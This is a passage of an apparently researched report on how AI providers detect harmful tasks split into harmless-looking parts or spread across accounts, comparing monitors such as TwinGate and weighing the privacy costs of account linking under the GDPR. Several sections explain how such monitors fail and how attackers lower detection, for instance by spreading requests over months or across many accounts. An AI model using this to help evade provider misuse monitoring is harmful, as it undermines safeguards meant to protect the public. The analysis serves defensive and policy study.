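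2. If it finds none, the trained encoder looks for the stored request with the closest goal. If the two are close enough, TwinGate blocks the new request.
3. Otherwise, TwinGate allows it.

TwinGate then stores both embeddings and the decision.

The earlier request in step 2 may not have looked suspicious, and TwinGate may well have allowed it. Whether a match indicates harm depends entirely on how the training arranged the requests.

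That training works by penalising the encoder when a part of a harmful task is closer to other requests than to its siblings, the other parts of the same task. For a part *i* and a sibling *p*, the penalty is

−ln( e<sup>*s<sub>ip</sub>*/*τ*</sup> ÷ Σ<sub>*j*</sub> e<sup>*s<sub>ij</sub>*/*τ*</sup> )

where *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the similarity of *i* and *j*, *τ* is a constant that controls how strongly close matches dominate, and the sum covers every other request in the training batch. The penalty is close to zero when the sibling accounts for nearly all of the sum.

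Suppose a batch has one sibling and two harmless requests, and *τ* is 0.1. Before training, the sibling might have a similarity of 0.2 and the harmless requests 0.5 and 0.1. The sibling then accounts for 4.7% of the sum, and the penalty is 3.1. If training changes the similarities to 0.8 for the sibling and 0.1 and 0 for the harmless requests, the sibling's share rises to 99.9% and the penalty falls to about 0.001.

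This formula only pushes harmless requests away and never pulls the parts of a harmless task together, so requests from honest people working on the same project should rarely match. When Sun and colleagues also pulled together the parts of each harmless task, performance collapsed.

They also included each complete harmful request in the training data. Two parts of a task may have little in common, but each has something in common with the whole, so drawing both towards the whole brings them closer to each other. Leaving out the complete requests made the results substantially worse. The test data contained no complete requests, since a real attacker would not send one.

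### What TwinGate caught

TwinGate caught more than 76% of harmful tasks, meaning it blocked at least one part of each, while blocking under 0.2% of harmless requests. At the same recall, a monitor that reads a fixed window of recent requests blocked more than 10% of harmless ones. Replacing the trained encoder with a large general-purpose one also gave far worse results.

That last finding is consistent with Liao and colleagues' test, in which general-purpose encoders usually picked the right match. Those encoders only had to find the closest stored question, while TwinGate has the stricter requirement of a cut-off that parts of an attack exceed and harmless requests almost never do.

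Some of the attack always gets through because the first part has no earlier part to match. On average, TwinGate first blocked a request at part 2.65, after the attacker had received one or two answers. Sun and colleagues also tried waiting for more evidence.

| Earlier matches required | Harmful tasks caught | Average part at first block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77% | 2.65 |
| 2 | 73% | 3.40 |
| 3 | 51% | 4.11 |

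Requiring only one match is risky for honest users, because one coincidence is enough to block them. The risk grows with the size of the memory, since every stored request is another chance of a false match. The test set held about 362,000 requests, so if the memory started empty, the average request had about 181,000 earlier ones to match. With six million in memory and the same chance of a false match per pair, a false-positive rate of 0.2% would become about 6%. A larger memory would also contain more near-duplicates that had already been approved, and copying those approvals would offset part of the increase. To offset the rest, the provider would have to require closer matches and accept lower recall.

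Six million is a realistic figure because one of the test machine's graphics processors could hold that many requests. At 1,000 requests a second, its memory would fill up in 100 minutes. Sun and colleagues reduced the problem by merging similar old requests. TwinGate then performed almost as well with room for only a quarter of the traffic, even when they spaced the parts of each attack as far apart as possible. At that ratio, the same memory would cover nearly seven hours of traffic, so catching an attack that lasts for weeks would still require much more storage.

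### Comparing the two designs

| | Brown and colleagues' monitor | TwinGate |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | Similar meaning, plus suspicion scores | Shared goal |
| Who decides that a group is harmful | A language-model judge | The trained encoder, through distance alone |
| Effect of a false merge | The judge may read unrelated requests together | TwinGate blocks the later request |
| Harm tested | Hacking | Many kinds, from four public collections |
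| Simulated harmless traffic | Coding agents and web chats | Single requests, and harmless tasks split into parts |
| Ratio of harmless to harmful | 10 or 100 conversations to 1 | About 98 tasks or single requests to 1 |
| Recall | 65.8% of campaigns at 100 to 1 | Over 76% of tasks |
| False-positive rate | 1.47% of conversations | Under 0.2% of requests |

TwinGate's false-positive rate looks about seven times lower than the other monitor's, but it is measured per request instead of per conversation. At 0.2% per request, a conversation of ten requests would have about a 2% chance of at least one wrong block if the errors were independent. TwinGate could therefore wrongly interrupt conversations of eight or more requests more often than the other monitor does. The recall figures aren't comparable either, because a long hacking campaign gives a monitor many more chances to detect it than a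 question split into a few parts.

The simulated traffic differs in ways that favour each design. Brown and colleagues used transcripts of coding agents, whose honest work can look like hacking, so their harmless cases were probably harder. Sun and colleagues included harmless tasks split into parts, which tests whether splitting by itself causes false alarms. But they removed duplicates from their data, while real users often repeat each other's requests.

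The 300 students with one assignment would send duplicate questions, so TwinGate would copy its decision on the first question to the other 299. If that decision was right, the frozen encoder has prevented hundreds of possible false merges, but if it was wrong, the whole class is blocked. Brown and colleagues' monitor would put the students in one cluster, which the judge would probably read only if the assignment was about something like computer security.

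Neither test included many honest people who wanted the same components as the attackers. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added such people in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, and both designs performed much worse.

A provider could combine the two designs by using TwinGate's encoder to find possible matches and a judge to decide whether to block them. At TwinGate's reported rate, the encoder would send the judge at most 2,000 harmless requests per million. If the judge cleared nine in ten of those, at most 200 would be wrongly refused. Liao and colleagues' system is similar, but it sends every request to the judge, which would be slow and expensive for a large provider.

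## How much can be detected when accounts cannot be linked?

When nothing links an attacker's accounts, the provider has to rely on the requests themselves, as TwinGate does. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun and colleagues analysed how well any monitor could do in this situation. Two of them, Bowen Sun and Chaowei Xiao, had helped build TwinGate, so they were partly testing their own work.

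A *linkable group* is a set of requests that the provider can tie together through accounts, timing, routing or other records. An *access coalition* is a person or group that can collect all its answers in one place. Whether harm occurs depends on the coalition, but the provider sees only the linkable groups. Someone with three unconnected accounts is one coalition but three linkable groups, which is a false split. Ten strangers behind a reseller's account are ten coalitions but one linkable group, which is a false merge.

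### Two worlds with the same records

A harmful program might need three pieces of code, each with honest uses, and three new accounts might each request a different piece on the same day. One person could own all three accounts and assemble the program, or three unrelated programmers could each need one piece for their own project. If the wording, times and account details are the same in both cases, the provider's records are identical.

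A monitor that works from those records must behave the same way in both worlds. If it allows all three requests, the attacker succeeds in the first world. If it blocks the third, it stops an attack in the first world but refuses an honest programmer's request in the second, and the provider can't tell from its records which happened.

A more capable monitor has the same problem. Sun and colleagues prove that the argument extends to anything the provider computes from the requests, including embeddings, suspicion scores, summaries and the model's own draft answers. A better monitor can establish that three requests supply the three pieces of a harmful program, but not whether the answers reach the same person.

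Detection may still be worthwhile when accounts cannot be linked, because an attacker splitting a task across accounts need not be as common as unrelated honest people requesting the same pieces. If honest people hardly ever want one of the pieces, the provider can refuse it and seldom be wrong. The number of honest requests refused therefore depends on how many honest people want the same things as the attacker.

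### The price when every user looks new

Sun and colleagues calculate that cost for a provider that wants to prevent a fixed list of harmful tasks, each made of several parts. They assume that it recognises perfectly which part each request supplies. They measure failure by the attack success rate (ASR), here the attacker's chance of obtaining every part of the least protected task. The lowest rate that any monitor can achieve is

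ASR = max(0, 1 − *B*/*D*)

*B* is the average number of harmless requests that the provider is willing to block during one attack. *D* is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. *D* equals the number of requests honest users make for the part of each task they request least often, added up over all the tasks.

Suppose there are two tasks and 100 harmless requests for their parts.

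| Task | Harmless requests for each part | Cheapest part to block |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 for P, 40 for Q | P, at a cost of 10 |
| Second | 30 for R, 20 for S | S, at a cost of 20 |

Here *D* is 10 + 20 = 30. Blocking every request for P and S stops both tasks but turns away 30 honest requests. If the provider is willing to turn away only 15 honest requests on average, it can toss a coin at the start and block every request for P and S on heads, or nothing on tails. The attacker then succeeds 1 − 15/30 = 50% of the time. If the provider is willing to block only one honest request in 100, the attacker succeeds 1 − 1/30, or about 97%, of the time.

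No rule can do better, because the provider cannot tell the attacker's request for P apart from ten harmless ones. A rule that blocks the attacker's request half the time must also block five of the harmless ones on average. The provider should also use one coin for both tasks. Two separate coins would block just as many harmless requests on average, but an attacker who tried both tasks and needed only one would succeed 75% of the time.

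The formula assumes that the attacker gets one attempt at each part and has no other way to complete a task, that no part belongs to two tasks, and that the provider knows which parts honest users want least. Most importantly, it assumes that, given everything the provider can see, the attacker's request is equally likely to be any of the requests for that part. This assumption is the two-worlds argument stated as a probability. If the attacker leaves a recognisable trace, the assumption fails and the provider can do better than the formula allows.

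### Why returning customers make protection cheap

Sun and colleagues applied the formula to 91 tasks and 11,393 harmless requests for the same parts. When every user looked new, *D* was 1,998, so full protection meant blocking 17.54% of the harmless requests. With a limit of 1%, or about 114 requests, even this ideal monitor would let the attacker succeed about 94% of the time. When tasks share parts, fewer blocks are needed because one block can disrupt several tasks. Even with 80% of parts shared, though, full protection still meant blocking 13.41% of the harmless requests.

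The share of harmless requests blocked fell to about 0.80% when the harmless requests for each part came from one recognisable group that kept returning. The provider can then choose one part of each task and block the first request for it from any group it has not seen before. An engineering firm that asks for part P ten times loses only the first request, because the provider recognises it afterwards. An attacker who is new to the provider and has only one attempt does not get that part. Blocking one harmless request for each of the 91 tasks blocks 91 out of 11,393, or about 0.80%.

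The requests are the same in both cases. The improvement comes entirely from recognising honest customers, and it leaves new honest customers worse off.

Real customers would fall between these extremes. In 800 random groupings, the attacker typically succeeded 80% of the time against a provider using this newcomer rule with a 1% limit. The success rate ranged from 36% to 91% across the middle 90% of groupings. Repeated attempts raise the attacker's chance of success even in the groupings most favourable to the provider.

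### Ten policies tested

Sun and colleagues wrote 500 artificial cybersecurity programming tasks to compare practical monitors with the ideal one, and ran the tasks only in an isolated test environment. They kept a task if commercial models refused it as a whole, a smaller model could not complete it alone, and the answers to its separate parts worked when combined. Of the 262 tasks that qualified, 91 had at least ten harmless requests for every part.

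Language models wrote these matched requests, which each ask for the same function as one part of an attack, but in an honest setting. The researchers kept a matched request only if its answer passed the same automatic tests as the answer to the attack request. They also rotated which request counted as the attacker's, so that a monitor could not succeed by recognising a writing style. For ordinary traffic, they used 1.5 million requests from public chat logs and question collections.

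A policy was acceptable only if it blocked at most 1% of matched requests and 0.5% of ordinary ones. The researchers chose each policy's threshold on one set of tasks and tested it on 21 others.

| Policy | Attacks that succeeded | Matched harmless requests blocked | Within both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Classifier based on word patterns | 94.6% | 1.32% | No |
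| Granite Guardian, a general safety classifier | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| TwinGate | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Clustering monitor, adapted | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Judge that reads a running summary | 97.6% | 0.64% | Yes |
| Judge that compares requests with known harmful tasks | 94.4% | 1.38% | No |
| Judge that reads a neutral list of what users obtained | 100% | 0% | Yes |
| Checklist of parts, filled in by text similarity | 93.9% | 1.42% | No |
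| Checklist of parts, filled in perfectly for all users together | 0% | 22.34% | No |

One of the ten is the no-defence baseline, which leaves nine defences. The best one within both limits reduced attack success by only 2.4 percentage points. On 11 further families of tasks, every policy within the limits let at least 99% of attacks through. The running-summary judge cut attack success on those tasks to 2.5%, but only by blocking 65% of matched requests.

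Badly placed thresholds explain only part of this. When the researchers chose thresholds with hindsight for those 11 families, the lowest attack success rate within the 1% limit was still 96.3%. Allowing a policy to block 10% of matched requests lowered the rate to about 60%.

Five of the eight scoring methods could recognise what a request was for, separating requests for the listed parts from ordinary traffic with an AUC of about 0.97 to 0.99. But the monitors could not tell an attacker's request for a part from an honest person's. The running-summary judge, for example, blocked 0.65% of attack requests and 0.64% of matched honest requests. With about four parts to a task, blocking 0.65% of requests at random would disrupt about 2.5% of tasks, almost exactly the share the judge disrupted.

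### Perfect task knowledge with different units

The perfect checklist isolates the effect of the unit of aggregation because it interprets every request correctly. Sun and colleagues compared two versions of it with an imaginary monitor that can also identify who combines the answers.

| Whose answers the monitor adds up | Attacks that succeeded | Matched harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
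| Everyone's together | 0% | 22.34% |
| Each linkable group's separately | 100% | 0% |
| Each access coalition's separately | 0% | 0% |

When the monitor pools everyone's answers, it treats all customers as one person. Once different people have together obtained all but one part of a task, it has to refuse the last part to everyone. If a task has four parts, this makes roughly a quarter of the parts unavailable.

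The 22.34% comes from 2,167 matched requests for the 21 test tasks, so it isn't directly comparable with the 17.54% for all 91 tasks. On the same 21 tasks, a provider that knew all the requests in advance could get full protection by blocking about 17.1%. The checklist blocks more because it must refuse whichever part comes last, even if many honest people want that part.

In the 11 further families, with every attack request arriving from a new group, adding up each linkable group separately avoids false blocks, but every attack succeeds because no single group ever holds a complete set. The imaginary monitor blocks only the request that would complete a coalition's set. No provider has the information needed to do this, but the comparison shows how much it would help.

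Whether blocking 22% is intolerable depends partly on the denominator. In one simulation on the further families, requests for the listed parts made up only 0.061% of harmless traffic, so a checklist that blocked about a quarter of them would interrupt roughly one harmless request in 6,500. Sun and colleagues warn that this measure makes a policy look less disruptive whenever unrelated traffic grows, even though the people who need the blocked parts are no better off. The objection is fair, but a provider might still accept the disruption to prevent a few catastrophic harms. Such blocking would be much harder to justify for a long list of ordinary cybercrimes, because each added task puts another part off limits.

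### Why two monitors did better in their own tests

In the original tests of TwinGate and the clustering monitor, few honest people wanted the same things as the attackers, so a monitor could do well by recognising that a request was useful for an attack. Brown and colleagues, for instance, relied on "subtle features" that the parts of an attack share because they serve the same goal. When honest people's requests are matched to the attacker's, such features no longer identify the attacker.

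The retests probably exaggerate how badly the two designs would perform, though. TwinGate received only the first 64 tokens of each request, less than 5% of a typical one, and in the matched requests over half of that text was a shared template. After the researchers fixed this, TwinGate separated requests for the listed parts from ordinary traffic with an AUC of 0.78, but it was still no better than chance at separating the original attack requests from the matched ones.

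Even the repaired version had no usable threshold. Nearly every request for a listed part had an almost identical neighbour in TwinGate's memory, so the requests' similarity scores were too close together for a threshold to separate. Settings that stayed within the 1% limit on matched requests blocked 43% to 63% of ordinary traffic.

The retest of the clustering monitor is weaker evidence. It used a small, 2-billion-parameter judge model that saw only the first 400 characters of each request. The matched requests were typically thousands of characters long, and almost all opened with more than 400 characters of background text, so the judge rarely saw the actual question. When the researchers removed that text, the judge gave 2,529 of 2,533 requests the same score. A stronger judge might pick up traces left by a careless attacker, but the limit given by the formula would still apply to an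 attacker who left none.

### How far the limits apply in practice

The proof is more secure than the percentages, which come from artificial programming tasks. The number of honest requests for each part reflects how many variants the language models produced, not how many real customers need it. The share of matched requests that full protection blocks depends on how unevenly honest demand is spread across the parts. If four parts are equally popular, it blocks 25%, but if one part has almost no honest use, it blocks almost none. There is no public data on which real users combine their answers, so the 0.80% and 17.54% are results for two invented populations, not estimates for any provider.

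Real attackers also leave traces more often than the theory assumes. Anthropic grouped the roughly 24,000 accounts in the first distillation campaigns it reported. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), which introduced the 30-prompt buffer, cites Anthropic's espionage case as evidence that banning linked accounts can work against a sophisticated group. But a provider caught the attackers in these cases, so they can't show how many groups remained unlinked.

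In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) inserted simulated distillation campaigns of 50 accounts into real chat traffic and tested whether they could be detected without linking the accounts. His most robust detector looked for accounts whose topics departed from normal in the same direction. On 17 weeks of held-out data, it caught every simple campaign and between 50% and 96% of disguised ones, with a false-alarm rate below 2%.

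Those campaigns were easier to find because they made up 14% to 50% of the monitored accounts. When the share was 2.5% or less, none of Khilar's detectors combined a low false-alarm rate with good recall. Distillation and honest testing can also look the same from the requests alone, and his most robust detector raised an alarm every time a harmless group ran a standard set of test questions from ten accounts.

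Khilar gives a limit for this problem too. If a harmless group that behaves exactly like the campaign appears in a fraction *π* of weeks, a provider that accepts false alarms in a fraction *α* of weeks can detect the campaign in at most *α*/*π* of weeks. For example, if such a group is present one week in ten and the false-alarm limit is 1%, the provider can detect the campaign in at most 10% of weeks.

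### What would add information

Sun and colleagues conclude that a provider needs evidence from outside the requests, or some control over what people can do with the answers. That evidence could include reliable account linking, payment records, an account's reputation, credentials that establish something about a user without revealing who they are, or trustworthy information about where answers go and what people do with them. Reputation could move honest customers from the harder case, where everyone looks new, towards the easier one, where the provider recognises them.

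The other approach makes it harder to combine answers, even if the provider never learns who is combining them. The provider could limit each account to authorised work, restrict which tools the model may use, run code only inside a closed environment, or release sensitive outputs more gradually. Limiting request rates and making new identities harder to obtain would make it harder to spread requests over many accounts. All of these measures inconvenience honest users or shut some of them out.

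Partial linking may be enough for large campaigns. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, Khilar's method could identify 96% to 100% of the campaign's accounts from similarities in their requests. He also gave the method the campaign's size and chose the thresholds with hindsight, so a provider should expect to identify a smaller share.

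## What does linking accounts cost in privacy?

Payment records, account links and long histories make distributed misuse easier to find, but nearly all the people they describe have done nothing wrong. The five units differ in how much of this personal information each requires.

| Unit | What the provider has to collect | How long the records stay useful | Who may see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | The text of one account's requests, or a summary of it | As long as the slowest misuse the provider wants to catch | The provider's software, and staff who review flags |
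| Customer organisation | Text from staff or customers, with a code for each person | The same | The provider, and often the customer's own security team |
| Shared payment detail or device | Card fingerprints, device details and network addresses | Even after an account closes, to recognise an owner who returns | The provider, payment processors and fraud-detection companies |
| Sybil cluster | All of the above, plus timing, for suspects and everyone else | Until the accounts have shown a common pattern | Investigators, and sometimes other providers or the authorities |
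| Task signature | Everyone's text or embeddings, but no names | As long as an attack lasts | The provider's software, and any reviewer who reads a group |

The units can't be ranked from most to least private because they expose different information. Matching payment cards can tie an account to a legal name, though it doesn't require reading anything customers wrote. A task signature doesn't use names, but creating one requires text from every customer, and that text can identify its writer.

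### How long providers keep conversations

Providers usually keep business customers' conversations for about a month. OpenAI's 30-day abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts, replies and classifier results, and the company can keep them longer if the law requires it. Anthropic keeps conversations with its strongest models for 30 days, and by default no employee can read them. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for example after an automated system flags it, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

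Anthropic may keep flagged material much longer. If a consumer's chat appears to break the rules, it may keep the text for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. Its business terms set the same periods.

If a provider deletes its logs after 30 days, an attacker can lower the chance of detection by spreading requests over several months. In the first worked example, 64 attack requests from one account had an 82% chance of raising a flag. Suppose the attacker spreads them evenly over four months, while the provider checks each month separately and then deletes the text. Each check covers 16 attack requests, and the chance of at least one flag falls to 44%, the same as if the attacker had used four accounts. Over 16 months, the chance falls to 25%, the same as with 16 accounts. Deletion therefore causes false splits between months, and the obvious remedy is to keep everyone's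 text for longer.

Keeping only a running score or an inventory of components would still leave people with innocent reasons for their requests marked as suspicious for years.

### What a link reveals that neither account does

Linking accounts can reveal sensitive information that neither account reveals on its own. For example, a nurse might have a work account in her own name and a private one under a pseudonym, where she asks for help with her drinking. If she pays for both with the same card and the provider links them while looking for sybil clusters, the provider would have a record that a named nurse may have a drinking problem, without anyone having read a new message.

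Advertising trackers can make the same kind of connection. *Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) found 13 chatbot platforms that leaked information about conversations to outside companies. On eight of them, a single company could match the conversation to the user's registration email address. Sometimes the conversation information and the email address arrived in separate requests, linked by a shared identifier.

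Linking accounts can also identify someone when neither account has a name. Suppose a service has ten million users. One account reveals a home town shared by one user in 1,000, which leaves 10,000 candidates. The other reveals an occupation shared by one in 2,000, which leaves 5,000. If the two facts are independent, only about five users match both.

*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) tested whether an AI agent with web search could identify people from a research group's real ChatGPT logs. The study removed identifying details from 30 privacy-relevant conversations and gave them all to the agent. The agent correctly named one member of the group by combining clues that were each too weak to identify that person. Most of the other conversations only narrowed the search to a broad set of people. One success among at most 12 possible users is limited evidence of how often this would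 work elsewhere.

### Recognising people by how they write

Language models can connect accounts that have no payment card, device or biographical fact in common. *PromptPrint* (Patel, Narayan and Patel, 2026) used 20 English prompts from each of 1,034 people who had used a public ChatGPT interface. The median prompt was 98 characters long. After training on 16 prompts from each person, the best system identified the writer of a new prompt 64.2% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing.

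Vocabulary mattered most. A system that counted only words and word pairs scored 63%, while one that used ten measures of style, such as sentence length and punctuation, scored 24.9%.

The 64.2% figure applies only when the writer is on the list. When a prompt might come from a stranger, the best system had an equal error rate of 38%, meaning that at the threshold where both errors were equally common, it accepted 38% of strangers and rejected 38% of genuine matches. Some of the successes may also come from repeated text, since Patel and colleagues don't describe removing duplicates.

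Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, did remove duplicates, many of which came from bots. In their scenario, everyone on a service switches to an anonymising proxy, which forwards prompts without names or network addresses. The provider knows who wrote the older conversations and tries to match the newest quarter to them by comparing embeddings.

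| | General chat | Work with coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| People in the whole dataset | 25,357 | 146 |
| Known users in each test | about 500–1,500 | about 30 |
| Known users matched correctly at least once | up to 10% | 50–75% |
| Unknown users wrongly matched at least once | at most 10% | at most 10% |

Programmers were much easier to recognise, even after the researchers removed file paths, usernames and project names. But there were also far fewer of them to choose between, so the two columns can't be compared directly. Tools that rewrite prompts to disguise the author made almost no difference.

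With these error rates, style would be a very poor way to find banned users. If 1,000 of a million new accounts belonged to people the provider had banned, the general-chat figures would give about 100 correct matches and 100,000 wrong ones.

Longer histories produce far better results. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, relied mainly on what people say about themselves. Their system summarises each person's posts, uses embeddings to find similar profiles, and has a reasoning model choose among the closest and produce a confidence estimate. They took 987 LinkedIn profiles and searched for the same people among about 89,000 Hacker News forum accounts, after removing names and links. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of its answers were correct, the system found 45.1% of the people. An older method that matched listed attributes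 found 0.1%.

In another test, they split Reddit users' histories into two parts a year apart, as if each person had abandoned one account and opened another. The system matched the two parts for about a third of the users at 99% precision. The Reddit users had written hundreds of comments, and the LinkedIn group had linked their profiles publicly, so both groups were probably easier to identify than someone trying to hide.

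For identifying an author, a stored collection of known writing seems to matter more than a capable model. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) asked an agent to suggest 20 possible authors for each of 1,000 news articles. The list included the true author 1.2% of the time when the agent used web search and the model's own knowledge, and 78.1% of the time when it had a database of earlier articles. An AI provider that keeps its users' conversations already has such a database.

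A model can identify a well-known writer from her text alone. In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper says Claude Opus 4.7 named her from unpublished drafts. SFist (2026) reports that a friend got the same answer on another computer, so the model was not reading her account details. Few people have published as much as Piper, but the nurse's provider would have months of her prompts, so paying for the second account with a different card might no longer keep it separate.

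### What data-protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about anyone who can be identified, directly or indirectly. A record that links two accounts is itself personal data.

The GDPR's purpose limitation rule requires an organisation to state why it collects data and bars it from using the data for an incompatible purpose. A provider that links accounts to find attackers can't freely reuse the links to target advertisements. Data minimisation limits the provider to the data its purpose requires. If shared devices expose most resale networks, a provider would find it hard to justify comparing everyone's writing as well. The GDPR also forbids keeping identifiable data for longer than necessary, so a provider can't store all text indefinitely in case a slow attack turns up.

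Monitoring needs a legal basis too, and providers will often rely on "legitimate interests". 2024 guidance from the European Data Protection Board, the body of EU privacy regulators, sets three conditions for this: the interest must be legitimate, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights of the people affected must not outweigh it. Under the GDPR's preamble, fraud prevention and network security qualify as legitimate interests, but only for strictly necessary processing. People's reasonable expectations also count, and far fewer customers would expect software to recognise their writing than would expect a fraud check on their card.

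The GDPR also limits decisions that software makes alone, if they have legal or similarly serious effects. It allows them only in certain circumstances, generally with a right to have a person review them. Regulators expect that person to have real authority to change the result. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit agency's score was an automated decision if lenders drew heavily on it. By analogy, a score for how likely an account is to belong to a sybil cluster might count as one if reviewers almost always follow it. Losing an AI account may be a serious effect for someone who earns a living with it, but probably not for a casual user.

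Banks, healthcare providers and law firms owe confidentiality to their clients and patients, and a 30-day copy of their data at another company can conflict with that duty. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that these firms could not adopt Anthropic's strongest models because storing proprietary data violates the GDPR. That claim is too broad, because the GDPR has no general ban on storage and much proprietary data isn't about people.

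### Security monitoring and its critics

The case for retaining data is strongest when it protects the customer. Anthropic argues that stolen credentials are hard to notice unless someone compares new traffic with the account's normal traffic. A longer record can also clear customers of suspicion. OpenAI points out that context helps distinguish legitimate work from misuse, so a security researcher whose single request looks alarming may benefit if the provider can see the rest of the project.

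The main objection is that a provider can't promise to use the records only for security. Pham and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on what could happen to people's most sensitive conversations in a lawsuit: "we could be required to produce that". Thieves and future managers may also want the records. A provider can avoid these risks by not storing the records.

Anthropic's newer system lets the business customer hold the text and review the alerts, which partly answers this objection. This is an improvement for a bank's clients, but the bank's employees may feel differently, because someone who works for their employer, rather than a stranger at a software company, now reads the text.

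Individual users don't get that choice. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that OpenAI's version, which the company was testing in August 2026, does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

### Clio and minimum group sizes

Anthropic built Clio to study what people do with Claude without having staff read their conversations. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

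1. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details.
2. Software turns the summaries into embeddings and groups similar ones.
3. Clio discards any group with too few conversations or too few accounts.
4. A model writes a title and description for each remaining group, again without private details.
5. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any that could still identify a person or a small organisation.

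Clio assigned the right category to 94% of 19,476 invented conversations whose topics the researchers knew. In a check on 5,000 real conversations, the researchers found no private information in the final descriptions.

The minimum group size protects people whose situation is unusual, because step 3 removes a group that consists of one person's court case. But the minimum is a number of accounts, so one person with enough accounts could fill a group alone.

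Clio has also exposed coordinated accounts. In one group, many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. Another group used the same complicated prompt structure to produce sexual role-play. Matching conversations by meaning was important because several of these campaigns varied their text enough to evade a search for identical strings.

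For this kind of work, however, Anthropic switches off the minimum sizes and the final check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace a group back to its accounts. A minimum size would hide a ring of five accounts, and staff can't ban an account without identifying it. The reassuring privacy results therefore apply to Clio as a research tool, not to the version used to catch the spammers. Tamkin and colleagues describe a different safeguard for this use, in which Anthropic takes no automatic action based on a Clio group alone.

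Even the research version of Clio has privacy weaknesses. In 2026 Anthropic let three outside institutions run studies through the tool, now called Anthropic Insights. An audit of that pilot failed to re-identify anyone, but in *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) extracted private medical details from invented chats in a local copy of Clio.

### Why a hash is not anonymous

OpenAI accepts hashed email addresses as end-user identifiers. These have the same weakness as ordinary hashes of card numbers, because anyone with a list of addresses can hash each one and look for a match. A provider with its own consumer app already has such a list, so it could in principle discover that an unnamed user of a counselling app is one of its named subscribers.

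Data like this is pseudonymous under the GDPR, but it is still personal data for anyone who has a realistic way to link it back to the person.

A random code is safer because no one can work out the name behind it by guessing, as long as the business keeps the table matching codes to names private. A hash with a secret key works too. But even with a random code, two providers that receive the same code through a gateway such as Vercel's could compare logs and combine one person's history without learning a name.

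### Limiting accounts without linking them

A provider can also try to limit how many accounts each person opens, for example to three a year, without finding out which accounts belong to whom. Internet engineers have been drafting a standard for this called anonymous rate-limited credentials.

1. The person proves once to an issuer that they are eligible, for example by showing an ID.
2. Their device picks a secret number *s* and sends it to the issuer in a disguised form. The issuer certifies it without seeing it.
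3. To open an account, the device chooses a counter *i* that it hasn't used yet (0, 1 or 2) and computes a tag, *T*<sup>1/(*s*+*i*)</sup>, where *T* is a public number for this provider and this year.
4. The device sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof. This convinces the provider that the tag comes from a certified secret and an allowed counter, but reveals neither.
5. The provider opens the account unless it has seen the tag before.

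A toy version uses remainders after division by 23, with *T* = 2 and *s* = 4. For the three counters, the exponents 1/4, 1/5 and 1/6 become 3, 9 and 2, because 4 × 3, 5 × 9 and 6 × 2 all leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 11. (Powers of 2 repeat every 11 steps here.)

| Account | Counter | Tag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 2³ = 8 | Opened |
| Second | 1 | 2⁹ = 512, remainder 6 | Opened |
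| Third | 2 | 2² = 4 | Opened |
| Fourth | 0 again | 8 | Refused |

Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can feasibly work backwards to *s* or tell that 8, 6 and 4 came from one person.

The cap makes an attacker's work harder. In the first worked example, splitting 64 requests over 16 accounts cut the chance of at least one flag to 25%. With only three accounts, that chance would be about 52%. The provider gets this improvement without learning anything about who owns which accounts.

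But it can't reconstruct one user's history, so an attack split over the three accounts can still look harmless on each. Banning one account also leaves the other two open. The cap depends on the issuer giving each person only one credential, and a criminal can rent credentials from people who don't need theirs.

Personhood credentials, which researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities proposed in 2024, can preserve more of the history. Each person gets one credential, which produces a different pseudonym for each service but keeps the same one within a service. A provider could then recognise a returning banned user without knowing their name, while two providers could not match their customers. But if the nurse had to present her credential for both of her accounts, the shared pseudonym would link them as surely as her card did.

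## Who is harmed when accounts are wrongly grouped?

A wrong link between two accounts can expose someone's private life even if the provider never acts on it. If the provider does act, the person may lose a service they use for work, or be accused, because of what somebody else did.

### Customers whose keys were stolen

In December 2024 Microsoft asked a Virginia court to let it seize the infrastructure of ten unnamed people. According to CyberScoop, they used stolen API keys to sell access to other customers' accounts on Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's service for renting OpenAI's models. Buyers made thousands of images that broke both companies' rules. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025) calls the network Storm-2139 and reports that some of the images were sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

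As in the campaign against European political parties, totalling activity by organisation would have implicated the victims of the theft. It would also have split the thieves' activity among the victims, so one theft can cause both a false merge and a false split. Microsoft pursued the people selling the access, so the case is a better example of the risk to customers than of an actual injustice.

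### People behind one network address

Some internet companies have hundreds or thousands of subscribers share one IPv4 address, an arrangement known as carrier-grade NAT. These subscribers usually don't know they share an address. *One IP address, many users* (Giotsas and Fayed, published by the network company Cloudflare in October 2025) measured how websites treat them.

They trained a classifier on more than 200,000 addresses of this kind, 180,000 that belonged to VPNs or proxies, and almost 900,000 that served one subscriber each. It sorted new addresses with 98% accuracy. They then compared the addresses behind carrier-grade NAT with the rest:

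- The median share of requests that looked automated was nearly the same, at 4.8% and 4.7%.
- The mean share was lower for the shared addresses, at 7% against 13.1%.
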